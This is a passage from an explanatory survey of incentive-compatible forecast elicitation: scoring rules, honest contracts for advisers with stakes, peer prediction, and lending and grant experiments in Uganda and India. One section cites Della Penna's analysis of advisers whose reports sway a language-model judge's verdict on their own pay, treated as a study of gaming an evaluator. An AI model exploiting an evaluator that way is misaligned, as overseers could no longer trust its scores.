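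The same proof shows that asking the adviser to report her stake as well doesn't help if the city wants its decision to depend only on her belief. Each expert can claim the other's stake without changing the decision, so both can choose from the same payments and steps 1 to 4 still apply. Under an exactly honest contract, the decision can therefore depend on an adviser's belief only if it also depends on her stake.

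A stake in the *event* causes trouble too. Cowgill credits Kadane and Winkler (1988) with the observation that outside stakes can make it impossible to separate a reported probability from the adviser's utility. Suppose an expert's own house would be flooded, and a dollar would then be worth one and a half times as much to her as it would otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.2, she weighs her possible payments as if it were

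(0.2 × 1.5) / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.27,

and that is what she reports, even if she doesn't care what the city builds. The models in this section and the budget model exclude this by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whatever happens.

### Asking for the belief and the stake together

In Cowgill's main example, a manufacturer is deciding whether to expand its capacity. If we take his unit to be a million dollars, expansion earns the firm $1 million if demand is high and loses $1 million if it is low. A division manager privately knows the probability p that demand will be high. She also privately values expansion at θ, which is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million, regardless of p.

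The best contract turns out to be very simple. If the firm expands and demand is low, the manager pays the firm 1 million dollars. Otherwise nobody pays anything. From expansion she expects

θ − (1 − p),

so she wants it if θ is at least 1 − p. The firm asks her for both numbers and expands in exactly those cases. She gets the decision she would choose for herself at these prices, so she can't gain by lying about either number. In fact the firm could simply ask her whether to expand. It would learn no less, since every pair of numbers on the same side of the cutoff leads to the same decision and payments.

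To check that 1 − p is the best cutoff, fix the manager's belief and suppose the firm expands if θ is at least z. It can then charge her an expected z for the expansion. The expansion itself is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the firm, and a share 1 − z of managers want it at that price. Expected profit is therefore

(2p − 1 + z) × (1 − z).

The derivative with respect to z is 2 × (1 − p − z), which is zero at z = 1 − p. Profit is then p² million dollars, which averages one third of a million dollars if all beliefs are equally likely.

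This treats each belief separately, as if the firm could see it. The firm can't, so a contract also has to stop an adviser from claiming a different belief to get better terms. Cowgill gives an exact condition for this. For any fixed report, the adviser's expected total is linear in her true stake θ and her true belief p. If honesty is her best choice, her expected total U(θ, p) is the maximum of these linear functions, so it must be convex in θ and p together. Its slope with respect to θ must equal the probability that the firm acts, and its slope with respect to p must equal the difference between her payments in the two outcomes, which Cowgill calls the *transfer tilt*. If she must also be willing to sign the contract, U can't be negative.

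In the example, U is θ + p − 1 where that is positive and zero elsewhere. This surface is flat up to a straight fold and then rises at a constant rate, so it is convex. Above the fold both slopes are 1, which means that the firm certainly expands and the manager is 1 million dollars better off if demand is high than if it is low. Below the fold both slopes are zero, so the contract passes the test. The test doesn't involve the probabilities of different stakes and beliefs, so the manager is honest even if the firm is wrong about those probabilities. In that case, though, a different contract might earn the firm more.

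### Implementation rent

Other cutoffs can require extra pay. Let R(p) be the expected total of a manager with belief p and the lowest possible stake (zero in this example). For a general cutoff c(p), Cowgill shows that a truthful contract exists if R is never negative and both R and R − c are convex. If c is a straight line or bends downward, R can be zero everywhere. If the slope of c increases at some point, the slope of R must increase there too, so some managers get more than they need to sign. The smallest possible average of R is the *implementation rent*.

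For the cutoff 1 − p, setting R = 0 gives R − c = p − 1, which is a straight line, so the rent is zero.

Now suppose the firm wants to expand whenever p is at least 0.75, even if the manager doesn't care about expansion. One cutoff that does this starts at 1, falls in a straight line to zero at p = 0.75 and stays there. The firm can implement it by adding a bonus of a third of a million dollars if it expands and demand is high. A manager with no stake then expects

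p/3 − (1 − p) = (4/3) × (p − 0.75)

from expansion, so she recommends it when p is above 0.75. But if she is certain of high demand, she gets the whole bonus, although a much smaller one would have persuaded her. The firm can't reduce it for her because it can't see how confident she is. If all beliefs are equally likely, this rent averages about 42,000 dollars.

In general, the rent is the sum of all upward changes in the slope of c, each multiplied by a weight. For a change at belief t, the weight is

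J(t) = average of max(p − t, 0) − max(μ − t, 0),

where μ is the mean belief. In the example, the slope rises by 4/3 at t = 0.75 and the weight is 0.25²/2 = 0.03125, which again gives about 42,000 dollars. Gradual upward bends count in the same way, with an integral in place of the sum.

Changing the cutoff here lowers the firm's average profit from about $333,000 to $271,000, because the new cutoff yields less even before subtracting the rent. But Cowgill shows that paying some rent can be worthwhile in other cases. He also solves a version in which optimistic managers tend to have larger stakes. Choosing the best cutoff separately for each belief then produces a cutoff that bends upward. Straightening it raises profit by about 7.1%, because the firm saves more in rent than it loses from worse decisions.

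### How much the stake still affects the decision

The low-demand fee makes the manager honest, but the firm still doesn't decide as it would if it knew her belief and had no contract with her. Without the contract, it would expand only when p was above one half. With the fee, a manager who values expansion at 900,000 dollars gets it even if she thinks the probability of high demand is only 0.2. The firm loses 600,000 dollars on average from such an expansion but expects to receive 800,000 from the fee.

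If all beliefs are equally likely, the two rules disagree in a quarter of cases. The firm's average profit from the expansion decisions alone falls from 250,000 dollars to about 167,000, and the manager's payments add about another 167,000. This suits a firm that wants the highest total, but not a city that wants the right flood barriers, because the city's expert would be buying part of the decision. The honest contract produces a lot of manipulation as the budget model defines it.

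A principal can limit the stake's influence to a narrow range of beliefs, but the rent rises as the range shrinks. Suppose the manufacturer never expands if p is below 0.45 and always expands if it is above 0.55, with a straight cutoff in between. The slope of the cutoff rises by 10 at 0.55, and the rent averages about 1.01 million dollars, while a free, honest forecast would improve the manufacturer's decisions by only 250,000 dollars. Cowgill shows that no contract can implement a cutoff with a jump, so the manufacturer cannot use a sharp threshold that ignores the stake altogether.

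The rent is proportional to the range of possible stakes, so the flood expert is much cheaper than the division manager. Suppose the barrier is worth somewhere between zero and 10,000 dollars to her. If she recommends building it, the city pays her 15,000 dollars if the flood comes, and she pays the city 85,000 if it doesn't. If she advises against it, nobody pays. The city then never builds when she puts the probability of a flood below 0.75, and always builds when she puts it above 0.85. If every probability she might hold is equally likely, the rent averages 1,125 dollars. Contracts like this look promising where the adviser's interest, unlike the division manager's, is tiny compared with what the decision is worth to the principal.

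### How the assumptions differ

| | Budget model | Known stake (Boutilier) | Private stake (Cowgill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers | Any number | One, with a sketch for several | One |
| What the principal knows about stakes | Nothing | The value of each decision, exactly or within limits | How likely each stake is, given the belief |
| Payments from adviser to principal | No | Allowed | Allowed |
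| Cap on spending | Yes | No | No |
| Aim | Small worst-case departure from a target | Best decision for the principal | Highest average profit after payments |

In practice, it matters most whether the firm can charge the adviser. If the division manager can't pay a million dollars, the firm could give her a million in advance and take it back if it expands and demand is low. Her incentives would be the same, but the firm would go from an average profit of 333,000 dollars to an average loss of 667,000, so it would do better not to ask her. Cowgill notes that limits on what the adviser can lose could change both the rent and the best contract.

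Adding advisers is also harder than in the budget model. Boutilier sketches a market in which experts revise a shared forecast one after another. In an ordinary market of this kind, each expert pays the previous one for her forecast, and the principal pays only the last. When the experts care about the decision, the principal has to subsidise each of them, so the cost grows in proportion to their number. He suggests starting with the experts who have the largest stakes, which can reduce the subsidy.

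### Why not ask advisers for everything they know?

Under Cowgill's contract, an adviser reports two numbers, far less than her full private information, which Wüthrich and colleagues consider impractical to ask for. In their model, that information includes what she would believe after seeing any combination of her colleagues' data. If each of the 20 experts had only two possible findings, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, and each expert would have to report more than a million probabilities. The city may also not know what kinds of findings are possible, in which case it couldn't draw up the questionnaire.

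Crémer and McLean, like Mezzetti, designed their mechanisms for *interdependent values*, as when a hydrologist's data changes what a barrier is worth to a landowner. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) cites a proof by Jehiel and Moldovanu that a single round of reports can't in general secure both honesty and the decision that is best for everyone as a group. Mezzetti solves this problem by using two rounds.

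For the city, it would work roughly as follows. The advisers report their information and the city decides. Later, in a second round, each adviser reports how much she actually gained or lost, and the city pays her according to what everyone else gained. Her own gain plus her payment then equals the total gain, so in the first round she wants the city to have accurate information. Her second report affects only other people's payments, so she has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

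The city would be aiming for a different decision, because the total includes the building firm's profits and the landowners' losses. It would also need far more money. If the barriers produced a total net gain of 10 million dollars, paying each of 20 experts on this basis would cost close to 200 million before the city charged them anything for taking part.

Later designs change what the advisers have to report. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) bases payments on data collected after the decision, so people don't have to report what they gained. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) has the designer first reward people for reporting their data honestly, then publish what the data jointly imply, and only then ask what each outcome is worth to them. For this, the designer must already know how every combination of data bears on the uncertain event,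 which is the knowledge the city hoped to get from its experts.

Wüthrich and colleagues object that the designer would have to know the underlying probabilities, but this seems too strong for Mezzetti's mechanism. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes honesty there as an *ex-post* equilibrium, which means that honesty is optimal whatever information the others have, as long as they are honest too, so it doesn't depend on how likely each possibility is. The city would still need to know how the reported information affects what the barriers are worth to each person.

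Crémer and McLean's approach does depend on the probabilities. Suppose two experts might own shares in the same building firm, and the city knows that a large holding by one makes a large holding by the other more likely. It could then offer each expert a bet on the other's report. On average, the bet would break even if she is honest about her own holding and lose money if she lies. To set the odds, the city has to know exactly how the two holdings are related. In the budget model, the experts' stakes are independent, so one expert's report contains no information about another's stake and the city can't construct such a bet.

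## Outcomes that are unseen, late or changed by the decision

The earlier sections cover outcomes that everybody eventually sees and that the decision can't change. Flood damage and the sales of a car that may never be launched don't meet these conditions. In such cases, even an adviser without a stake in the decision may have a reason to misreport.

Suppose the city asks one expert how likely flood damage is, and builds a barrier if she says at least 0.8. She thinks the chance of damage is 0.9 without a barrier and 0.1 with one. The city pays her 125,000 × (1 − (r − o)²) dollars, where o is now 1 if there is damage. If she reports 0.9, the city builds, there is probably no damage, and she expects $33,750. If she reports 0.79, the city doesn't build, and she expects about $112,200. The payment rule therefore rewards her for understating the risk and leaving the city unprotected, even though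 she has no stake in the barrier.

The city should have asked how likely damage is with a barrier and how likely it is without one, but it will only see what happens under the option it chooses.

### Why disinterested advisers misreport

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example of what goes wrong. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company will pay her only for how much she improves the forecast for the project it chooses.

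If she is honest, the company invests in wind. She hasn't improved the wind forecast, so she earns nothing. If she claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she earns an expected score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. She therefore gains by steering the company to the worse project, even though she doesn't care which one it chooses.

Othman and Sandholm first noticed this problem in 2010, for a single expert. Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve it. If the company is certain to reject a project, two experts who disagree only about that project expect the same pay from any given report, so no rule can give both of them a strict incentive to report their own beliefs.

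### Choosing every option some of the time

The company can restore the incentive by choosing at random, with some chance for every project, and paying

score / probability of the project it chose.

If a project has a 1% chance of being chosen, the company scores its forecast 1% of the time but pays a hundred times as much. On average, the expert earns what she would earn if the company could see the outcome of every project. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students prepare for all the questions if any of them might count and the unlikely ones count for more. The experts don't need to know the probabilities as long as they trust that none of them is zero, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) also notes.

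This remedy works poorly with a limited budget. If the city can pay at most β and divides the score by 0.01, the score before the division can't exceed 1% of β. The city also has to set the score before anyone knows which option will be the unlikely one, so under this formula it has to shrink the scores for all of them.

Suppose the city is choosing between two bridge designs, A and B, and wants the one more likely to stay within a cost limit. It has a budget of 5 million dollars to pay its one adviser, and the choice of A is worth 10,000 dollars to her. If she believes that B's chance of staying within the limit is higher by d, her cheapest lie is to raise her forecast for A by d/2 and lower the one for B by d/2. If the city could see both outcomes whatever it built, it could spend half the budget on each forecast. The lie would then cost her 1.25 million × d² dollars, so she would tell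 it only if d was below about 0.09.

With the lottery, the result depends on how often the city is willing to build the design that looks worse. The last column assumes that the worse design costs the city 20 million dollars more:

| Chance of building the design that looks worse | Highest possible score | B's largest advantage that she would hide | Expected cost of the lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
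| 0.1% | $5,000 | any | $20,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | 0.63 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | 0.18 | $2 million |
| 25% | $1.25 million | 0.09 | $5 million |

A lottery that rarely picks the wrong bridge therefore does almost nothing to keep the adviser honest, and making it pick the wrong bridge often enough to keep her fairly honest would cost as much as the whole budget. A city probably wouldn't go through with it either, because it would have to build a design it had just learned was poor if the lottery picked it.

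Without a cap on payments, the lottery creates a small chance that the principal will owe a very large sum. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party. With a 1% lottery and scores of up to 5 million dollars, the insurer would have to be ready to pay 500 million dollars for a single forecast.

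*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by scoring forecasts against a proxy, something the principal will see whatever it decides. For example, the city could commission an independent cost review of both designs and keep the results secret until the adviser reports. Suppose the review is right 80% of the time about whether a design will stay within the limit. An adviser who believes a design will do so with probability q should then expect a favourable review with probability 0.2 + 0.6q. A misreport of x moves her forecast of the review by 0.6x, so her expected loss is 36% of what it would be if the city could see the real outcome. The adviser with the 10,000 dollar interest would hide an advantage of up to about 0.15. This is much better than a 1% lottery, but it requires a reviewer the adviser can't influence, and the city has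 to know how reliable the review is.

### Asking for a recommendation

The city could also ask the adviser only which design to build, then pay her 5 million dollars if the bridge stays within the limit and nothing otherwise. Chen and colleagues study arrangements like this, in which the adviser gets a share of the principal's success. She then wants the city to choose the better design, so it can follow her recommendation without a lottery.

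This also works well when she has a stake in the choice. If B is better by d, recommending A costs her 5 million × d dollars, which is proportional to d rather than to its square. If she stood to gain 10,000 dollars from A, she would recommend it over B only if d was below 0.002. In general, an adviser who receives a share s of the principal's gains and has an outside interest D in the choice can cost the principal at most D/s on average. With a 5% share and an interest of 10,000 dollars, the limit is 200,000 dollars. With the single bet at 0.8 in the barrier example, the city also doesn't need to know what would have happened if it had built, because it pays a fixed sum for any report below 0.8.

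If the city also wants to know how likely the recommended design is to succeed, it can't simply add an ordinary accuracy payment. With a budget of 5 million and the full-range quadratic rule, an adviser expects 3.8 million for recommending a design with a 0.6 chance of success, but about 4.76 million for one with a 0.05 chance, because its failure is easy to predict.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that a payment rule which avoids this problem must amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. For the bridge, one such rule is

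payment = (β/2) × (1 + 2·r·o − r²),

where r is the probability of success she reports for the design she recommends, and o is 1 if it succeeds. By reporting r, she buys β × r shares that each pay one dollar if the bridge succeeds. The next share always costs r dollars, so she stops buying when r equals her belief. The fixed fee of β/2 keeps the payment from going below zero. Her expected payment when she is honest is (β/2) × (1 + q²), which rises with the chance of success. The design with a 0.6 chance now earns her 3.4 million and the other about 2.5 million.

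In return, the city gives up reliable information about the design she rejects. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, apart from the recommendation, such a rule can strictly reward her for reporting only the expected value of the project's outcome to the city. That is enough for a yes-or-no outcome, but if the city cares about the final cost, it can learn the average and not the risk of a disastrous overrun. A private company can use its own shares to reward her, while a city has to define success precisely enough to pay for it.

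Using several advisers is harder, since the city can follow only one recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their results to this case and conclude that no adviser should be able to sell shares short, because she would then profit if the project went badly.

### Making advisers compete

In Hudson's *joint scoring* (2024), advisers compete with each other. According to Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), the method addresses an adviser's incentive to steer the principal toward predictable actions, and a zero-sum contest can remove that incentive under suitable conditions.

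For example, in a simple contest for the bridge, two advisers each rate both designs at the same time, and the city builds the one with the highest single rating. Each adviser gets half the budget, plus or minus half the budget times the difference between their quadratic scores for the design the city built, so the payments always total 5 million dollars.

If the advisers have the same beliefs and one is honest, the other can't expect to beat the honest one on either design, so she has nothing to gain by steering the city toward one of them. If she underrates a good design, her honest rival's rating gets it built and the rival wins. The city needs no lottery, and misreporting the winning design's rating by x costs $2.5 million × x².

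The argument fails when the advisers disagree. Suppose the first gives A a 0.60 chance and her rival gives it 0.40, while both give B 0.62. If both report honestly, the city builds B and they tie. But if the first adviser reports 0.63 for A, the city builds A, and she expects to win about $97,750 because she thinks her rival's 0.40 is much too low. She steers the city away from the design she considers better to win the contest.

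Joint scoring doesn't remove outside stakes either. When advisers share the same beliefs, one who gains 10,000 dollars from A overstates A's chances whenever B's advantage is below about 0.06. If both advisers want A, they can agree on the same false rating, and neither loses anything because their scores are equal. But either could gain by breaking the agreement. If both promise to report 0.90 for a design they believe has a 0.60 chance of success, one who reports 0.60 instead could expect to win 225,000 dollars.

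### Advisers who can change the outcome

An adviser may also be able to make her forecast come true. Suppose an employee reports a 0.1 chance that her team will release its software on time, and her company pays her by the full-range rule with a maximum of 125,000 dollars. She gets 123,750 dollars if the release is late and 23,750 dollars if it is on time, so the accuracy payment gives her a 100,000-dollar incentive to delay the release.

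The company can avoid this by using the share rule from the bridge example, with o equal to 1 for an on-time release. She then earns more from success than from failure whatever she reports. But the incentive for honesty is only half as strong, because a misreport of x costs her 62,500 × x² dollars instead of 125,000 × x². The difference between her payments for success and failure can now range only from zero to 125,000 dollars, instead of from −125,000 to 125,000, which limits how much the rule can make a misreport cost her.

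Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a rule *principal-aligned* if it removes incentives for harmful actions of this kind. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, Shi and colleagues show that with n advisers the principal may have to pay up to n times as much as it would if nobody could influence the outcome. For example, in a market where the principal pays only the last adviser, an adviser who correctly lowers the forecast earns more if the project fails. To correct this, the principal has to give her a share in the project's success, and each further adviser may need a share too. A principal that already scores its advisers separately has accepted most of this cost, and its main concern is the weaker incentive.

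### Advisers who can sway the verdict

An adviser may find it easier to influence the official who decides whether the event happened than to influence the event itself. For example, whether a bridge stayed within its cost limit can depend on which items the official counts, and the adviser's report may affect that judgement if the official has read it. Della Penna studies this problem mainly for language models that read advice and then judge it, but the argument also applies to human officials. The report should be allowed to influence the decision, but not the verdict that determines the adviser's pay.

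Let ε be the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ from what a procedure free of the adviser's influence would give. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest payments, and D the most that the adviser can gain from the decision by lying. Della Penna proves that honesty is her best choice if every lie would cost her, under the clean procedure, more than

D + 2 × L × ε.

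The factor of 2 arises because the distorted verdict can lower her pay by up to L × ε when she is honest and raise it by up to the same amount when she lies.

Suppose L is 125,000 dollars, ε is 0.05, and the cheapest lie costs 10,000 dollars under the clean procedure. Even if D is zero, this falls short of the required 12,500 dollars. Doubling the payments raises the two figures to 20,000 and 25,000 dollars, which still leaves a shortfall. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, which stays the same, but the reward for gaming the verdict grows along with the pay.

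The principal can instead use the clean procedure in some cases, chosen by a lottery that the adviser can't influence. If it does this with probability p, ε falls to (1 − p) × ε. In the example, if D is 2,000 dollars, p has to be slightly more than 36%. The lottery must not depend on the report, since the adviser would otherwise lie only when a check was unlikely.

This condition assumes that every lie costs the adviser at least some fixed amount in expected pay. That can be true if she picks from a few possible answers. If she can report any probability, very small lies cost her almost nothing, so the condition can never cover all of them when she has a stake in the decision. A biased official can also distort her report even if she has no stake. If he leans toward one verdict by five percentage points and she knows it, the quadratic rule gives her the highest expected pay for reporting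 that verdict's probability five points too high, and a larger budget only strengthens this incentive.

### Outcomes that come late

The city pays for accuracy only after five years, while the expert's shares in the building firm may rise as soon as the city announces its plans. If she discounts future money by 10% a year, a dollar in five years is worth about 62 cents to her now. Under the original flood payments, her exaggeration grows from 0.06 to about 0.097, as if the city had cut its budget to 3.1 million.

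The city can make up for part of this by investing the money in the meantime. If it earns 4% a year and adds the interest to her payment, she exaggerates by about 0.079. But if a question takes fifty years to settle, a dollar paid then is worth less than one cent to her today, or about six cents with the interest. An expert who doubts that a future council will honour the contract, or that she will live to collect the money, has even less reason to be accurate. The city could pay her sooner for forecasting related events, such as the highest river level each winter. These are again proxies, and they help only to the extent that they are related to the question the city cares about.

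### Scoring reports against other reports

If nobody will ever see the outcome, the city can still compare the experts' answers with each other. This method is called *peer prediction*, and it relies on people who study the same thing tending to find related evidence. Suppose high and low flood risk are equally likely, and each expert's data points to the right answer 70% of the time. The city pays an expert 100,000 dollars if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Two honest experts agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). An expert who reports the opposite of what her data shows agrees with an honest colleague only 42% of the time, so she earns 16,000 dollars more on average by being honest.

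This depends on high and low risk being equally likely. If only one site in ten is high-risk, an expert whose data points to high risk expects a colleague's data to do so only 38% of the time. She can expect to earn more by saying "low", so the payments discourage the warnings the city most needs. The city can correct this by paying more for agreement on the rarer answer, but it has to know how rare that answer is.

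Coordination is a more serious weakness. If all the experts say "high" whatever their data shows, they always match and each earns 100,000 dollars, compared with an average of 58,000 for honest reporting. Experts with ties to builders would prefer that answer anyway, so accuracy pay now adds to their incentive to give it. When the city can see the outcome, by contrast, an expert who says "high" against her own data expects to lose some accuracy pay.

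The city can make this harder by asking about many sites and subtracting a payment whenever two experts give the same answer about *different* sites. Experts who always say "high" then earn nothing, while honest experts still earn 8,000 dollars on average. But if a builder wants barriers at half of the sites and circulates a list of them, experts who follow the list earn 50,000 dollars.

Wüthrich and colleagues write that they know of no peer prediction model that deals with stakes from outside the mechanism. They can't simply add peer prediction to their own model, which assumes that the experts' data is independent. One expert's data is then no guide to another's, so there is no reason to expect honest experts to agree.

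Comparing experts does help with a different problem, which arises when the city pays all its experts according to whether their majority answer turns out to be right. In a large group, a single expert rarely changes the majority, so lying hardly affects her pay. Della Penna calculates a limit on how much honesty is worth to an expert in a setting with two hidden facts, each observed by its own group of experts, and a joint conclusion that depends on both. If each expert is right 70% of the time, honesty is worth at most 42% of the maximum payment in a group of three, and about 3% in a group of 21. If the city instead compares each expert with the majority of the others in her group, the value of honesty approaches 40% as the group grows, provided the others are honest.

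Random checks of the truth can disrupt coordinated lying, but they have to be frequent. In the example with equally likely risks, suppose all the other experts say "high" and one expert's data points to low risk. When the city checks the truth, it pays her for being right instead of for matching. She still does better by saying "high" unless the city checks more than 71% of the time. If the city pays only 10,000 dollars for a match but still pays 100,000 for a correct answer when it checks, that threshold falls to 20%, but most of her incentive then comes from the checks.

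Wüthrich and colleagues mention a hybrid that Moroz proposed in 2026, in which claims that the combined report is wrong can lead to a costly check of the truth. In equilibrium, it works much like ordinary peer prediction. It should need fewer checks than a lottery would, but somebody has to be able to find out the truth when a dispute arises, and nobody can do that for a car the company never launched.

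## Evidence from village lending, markets and the laboratory

In the model, advisers always pick the report with the highest expected total. Testing whether real advisers do this would require giving them a stake and a payment rule, then comparing their reports with the truth. Wüthrich and colleagues have data from real advisers but haven't used it for such a test.

### Loans to farmers in Uganda

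In 2021, Wüthrich and colleagues ran a lending study in four Ugandan villages with Makerere University. They asked people in each village how likely their neighbours were to repay a loan, and lent about $80 to each of 79 farmers. They collected 340 reports, a little over four per borrower. The average reported probability of repayment was 0.83, and 85% of the borrowers repaid in full, so the villagers were about right on the overall rate.

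The study had four versions. The lender either gave loans to all applicants or only to those with the highest ratings, and it either paid advisers for accuracy or gave them a fixed amount. None of the versions used the adaptive-payment rule. Comparing them could show whether neighbours exaggerate when their ratings decide who gets a loan, and whether accuracy pay reduces this, but the authors pool the reports from all four. Only about a dozen borrowers failed to repay in full, so a four-way comparison of accuracy would have been very imprecise anyway.

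Instead, the authors use the data to set up a simulation. A lender earns 20% interest if the borrower repays, and loses the whole loan otherwise. If it lends the full amount to everybody, its average profit is 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.02 of each loan, or $1.60 on a loan of $80. It can also ask advisers and let the size of the loan rise with their mean report, from some minimum up to the full amount. In most of the simulations, a mean report that is 0.1 higher adds a quarter of the full amount. The authors look for the minimum loan and the range of reports that give the lender the highest profit after it has paid the advisers:

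| Advisers per borrower | Best average profit (share of the full loan) | Profit on a full loan of $80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (full loan to everybody) | 0.02 | $1.60 |
| 10 | 0.0186 | $1.49 |
| 500 | 0.0375 | $3.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | $3.20 |

With 500 advisers, the best rule lends 40% of the full amount to borrowers with a mean report below about 0.69, and the full amount to those above about 0.9. With ten advisers, lending to everybody looks slightly better, but the difference is no larger than the simulation's random error (about 0.0014, if each of its 100,000 trials is one loan). According to the paper, ten advisers are enough to beat lending to everybody if the loan rises less steeply with the mean report, by only a tenth of the full amount for each 0.1.

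### What the simulation assumes

The simulated profits measure the value of honest information to the lender, minus what the lender pays for it. The simulation sets the budget by Theorem 5, so that a briber who pays advisers a share of the loan gains nothing. It also assumes that every report is truthful, so the profits can't show how well the payments resist manipulation.

The simulation also assumes that the villagers know who will repay. It treats the spread of the average ratings as the spread of the true repayment probabilities, so it would give the same profits if the highly rated farmers in Uganda had repaid no more often than the others. The villagers often disagreed about the same farmer, so averages of about four reports would vary even if all the farmers were equally reliable. Such chance variation accounts for about a quarter of the variance that the simulation treats as real.

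Each simulated adviser then makes an independent error, so the errors of 500 advisers almost cancel out. But real neighbours who have heard the same rumour about a farmer will make the same mistake, and asking more people who heard it doesn't correct it.

The pay is a further problem. In the simulation, the briber could be a friend who receives 10% of whatever the farmer borrows. At the most profitable setting for 500 advisers, the differentiable sensitivity is 0.00625, and Theorem 5 requires a budget of

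6 × (0.1/0.4) × 0.00625 ≈ 0.0094

of the full loan. On $80 this is 75 cents, or 0.15 cents per adviser, and hardly anybody would think about a question for that. If the lender used the same rule with only ten advisers, it would need a budget of $37.50. It would expect to pay out about $15.50 of this on a typical borrower, which is nearly all of the $16 in interest on a full loan that the borrower repays.

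The 75 cents also protect the lender only if the friend offers a share of the loan. Suppose all 500 advisers think a farmer has an even chance of repaying, and the friend offers each of them a fixed sum to report certainty instead. Together they would lose about five cents in expected pay, so he could buy all 500 reports for a little more than that. The loan would rise from $32 to $80, which is worth $4.80 to him. (He would probably spend more than that on walking around the village.)

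Theorem 5 does not protect against neighbours who want the farmer to get the loan for their own reasons, perhaps because he is a cousin or owes them money. In a village, such interests are probably more common than bribes.

### Neighbours who decide on grants

Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, measured how much interests of this kind distort reports. They put 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, Maharashtra, India, into 274 groups of about five neighbours. They asked each owner to rank the members of their group, including themselves, on matters such as household income, business profits and assets. They could compare these rankings with figures the owners had given for their own households in an earlier survey, before hearing about the rankings.

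Each group then held a lottery for one or two $100 grants, in which everybody started with 20 tickets. In half of the groups, the researchers said they would use the rankings only for research. In the other half, they said the person the group ranked highest on a question would get extra tickets, which gave participants a reason to rank themselves, their relatives and their friends too high.

Many of them did. The correlation between the rankings and the true figures was 24% to 35% lower when the rankings affected the lottery. J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, summarizes the study in *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, which gives the fall in accuracy as 30% to 34%.

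The researchers also offered half of the groups payments for honesty. A participant who reported what she truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. According to J-PAL, these payments more than doubled the accuracy of the rankings in the groups where grants were at stake, and using the method would add only 40 rupees (70 cents) to a lender's cost for each loan. The researchers also had participants in half of the groups show each other their rankings, but this made little difference when grants were at stake.

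Even a doubling leaves the rankings far from perfect. Across all groups, a household that neighbours ranked ten percentiles higher for assets was on average only about two percentiles higher by its own figures.

### What the payments in India changed

The experiment supports two of the model's predictions, that a stake distorts reports and that a modest payment reduces the distortion. But the payments may have worked partly for reasons the model leaves out.

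J-PAL reports that the payments also doubled accuracy in groups where nothing was at stake. An adviser in the model already has a belief, and without a stake she has no reason to misstate it. Participants without a stake probably thought harder when they were paid for accuracy, and those with a stake may have done the same. Hussam and colleagues find that the payments also made people less likely to favour family and close friends, so some of the improvement did come from greater honesty.

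Paid participants also had to predict how their neighbours would rank each person, by dividing 20 coins among the possible ranks. This was a form of peer prediction, which let the researchers pay people on the spot. They chose it because nobody can observe how much an individual business gains from a grant, since nobody knows how it would have done without one, and because they doubted that participants would trust outsiders to pay them later. The unpaid groups skipped the prediction task (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2021, online appendix). Thinking about what the neighbours would say might improve a ranking without any payment, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the money.

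The payments did little to improve people's reports about themselves. One possible reason, based on the model, is that participants value a lottery ticket for themselves more than one for a cousin, so the same payment may stop them from misreporting to help a cousin but not to help themselves. People may also sincerely overrate their own businesses, and paying them to report their beliefs wouldn't correct that.

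Testing the model more closely would require knowing how large participants thought the stakes were. The researchers gave only one extra ticket per question. In a group of five with one grant, this raises the winner's chance from 20% to 20.8%, which is worth about 80 cents. But they didn't tell participants how many extra tickets to expect, and some may have imagined a much larger advantage. The experiment also used only one level of pay, so it can't show whether doubling the budget would halve the manipulation.

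Participants also ranked each other by how much extra profit they would make from a grant, which is the information a lender would most like to buy. In the published version of the paper, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) estimate an average return of 9.4% a month, and between 24% and 30% for the people whom their neighbours placed in the top third. The researchers collected these rankings before they mentioned any extra tickets, and never used them to allocate grants. A lender who did use them that way might therefore get less accurate rankings.

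Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, checked the analysis and found that the results held up. They also found a coding error that affected the comparison between the neighbours' rankings and ordinary data such as education and past profits. After the correction, the businesses that looked best on ordinary data alone earned a return of 25.8% a month, and those that looked best on both ordinary data and the neighbours' rankings earned 37.8%. Asking the neighbours is therefore still useful to a lender that already has good records.

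### Explaining the scoring rule

The participants in India never saw the formula that determined their pay. The researchers told them that honest people would earn more on average and showed them a short video explaining the basic idea. This may have been wise, since *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that giving people such details made their reports less truthful.

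The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, the researchers selected a red or a blue urn at random, told the students the probability that it was red (for example, eight in ten), and asked them to report that probability. Because the students had just been told the correct answer, the researchers could recognise a false report without guessing what anyone believed.

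A student who reported r won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the urn was red and 1 − r² if it was blue. This is the full-range quadratic rule, with chances of winning a prize in place of money. An honest report gives the best overall chance of winning the only prize, so even a student who dislikes risk should be honest.

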